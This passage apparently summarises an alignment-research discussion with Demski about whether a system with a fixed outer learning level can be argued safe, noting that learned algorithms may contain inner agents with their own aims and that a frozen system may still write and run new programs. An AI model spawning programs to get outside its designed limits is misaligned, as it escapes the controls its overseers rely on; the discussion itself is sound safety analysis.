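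A participant in the same discussion doubted that the obstacle was central. He would prefer a system with a fixed outer level, in which the learning algorithm never changes but what it learns can become very powerful. It might be easier to argue that such a system will behave well, since nobody would have to show that the outer level approves its own replacement. Demski replied that we can't rule out that an unknown learned algorithm contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. Knowing what the system converges to wouldn't help either, because convergence takes too long. The participant answered that a good enough guarantee would include containing such agents, but conceded that people were unlikely to work out how to align them within two decades.

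Like the rules for the chocolate problem, a fixed outer level doesn't cover ordinary actions that happen to start another program. A designer can freeze a learning algorithm, but the system it has trained may still write and run a different program.
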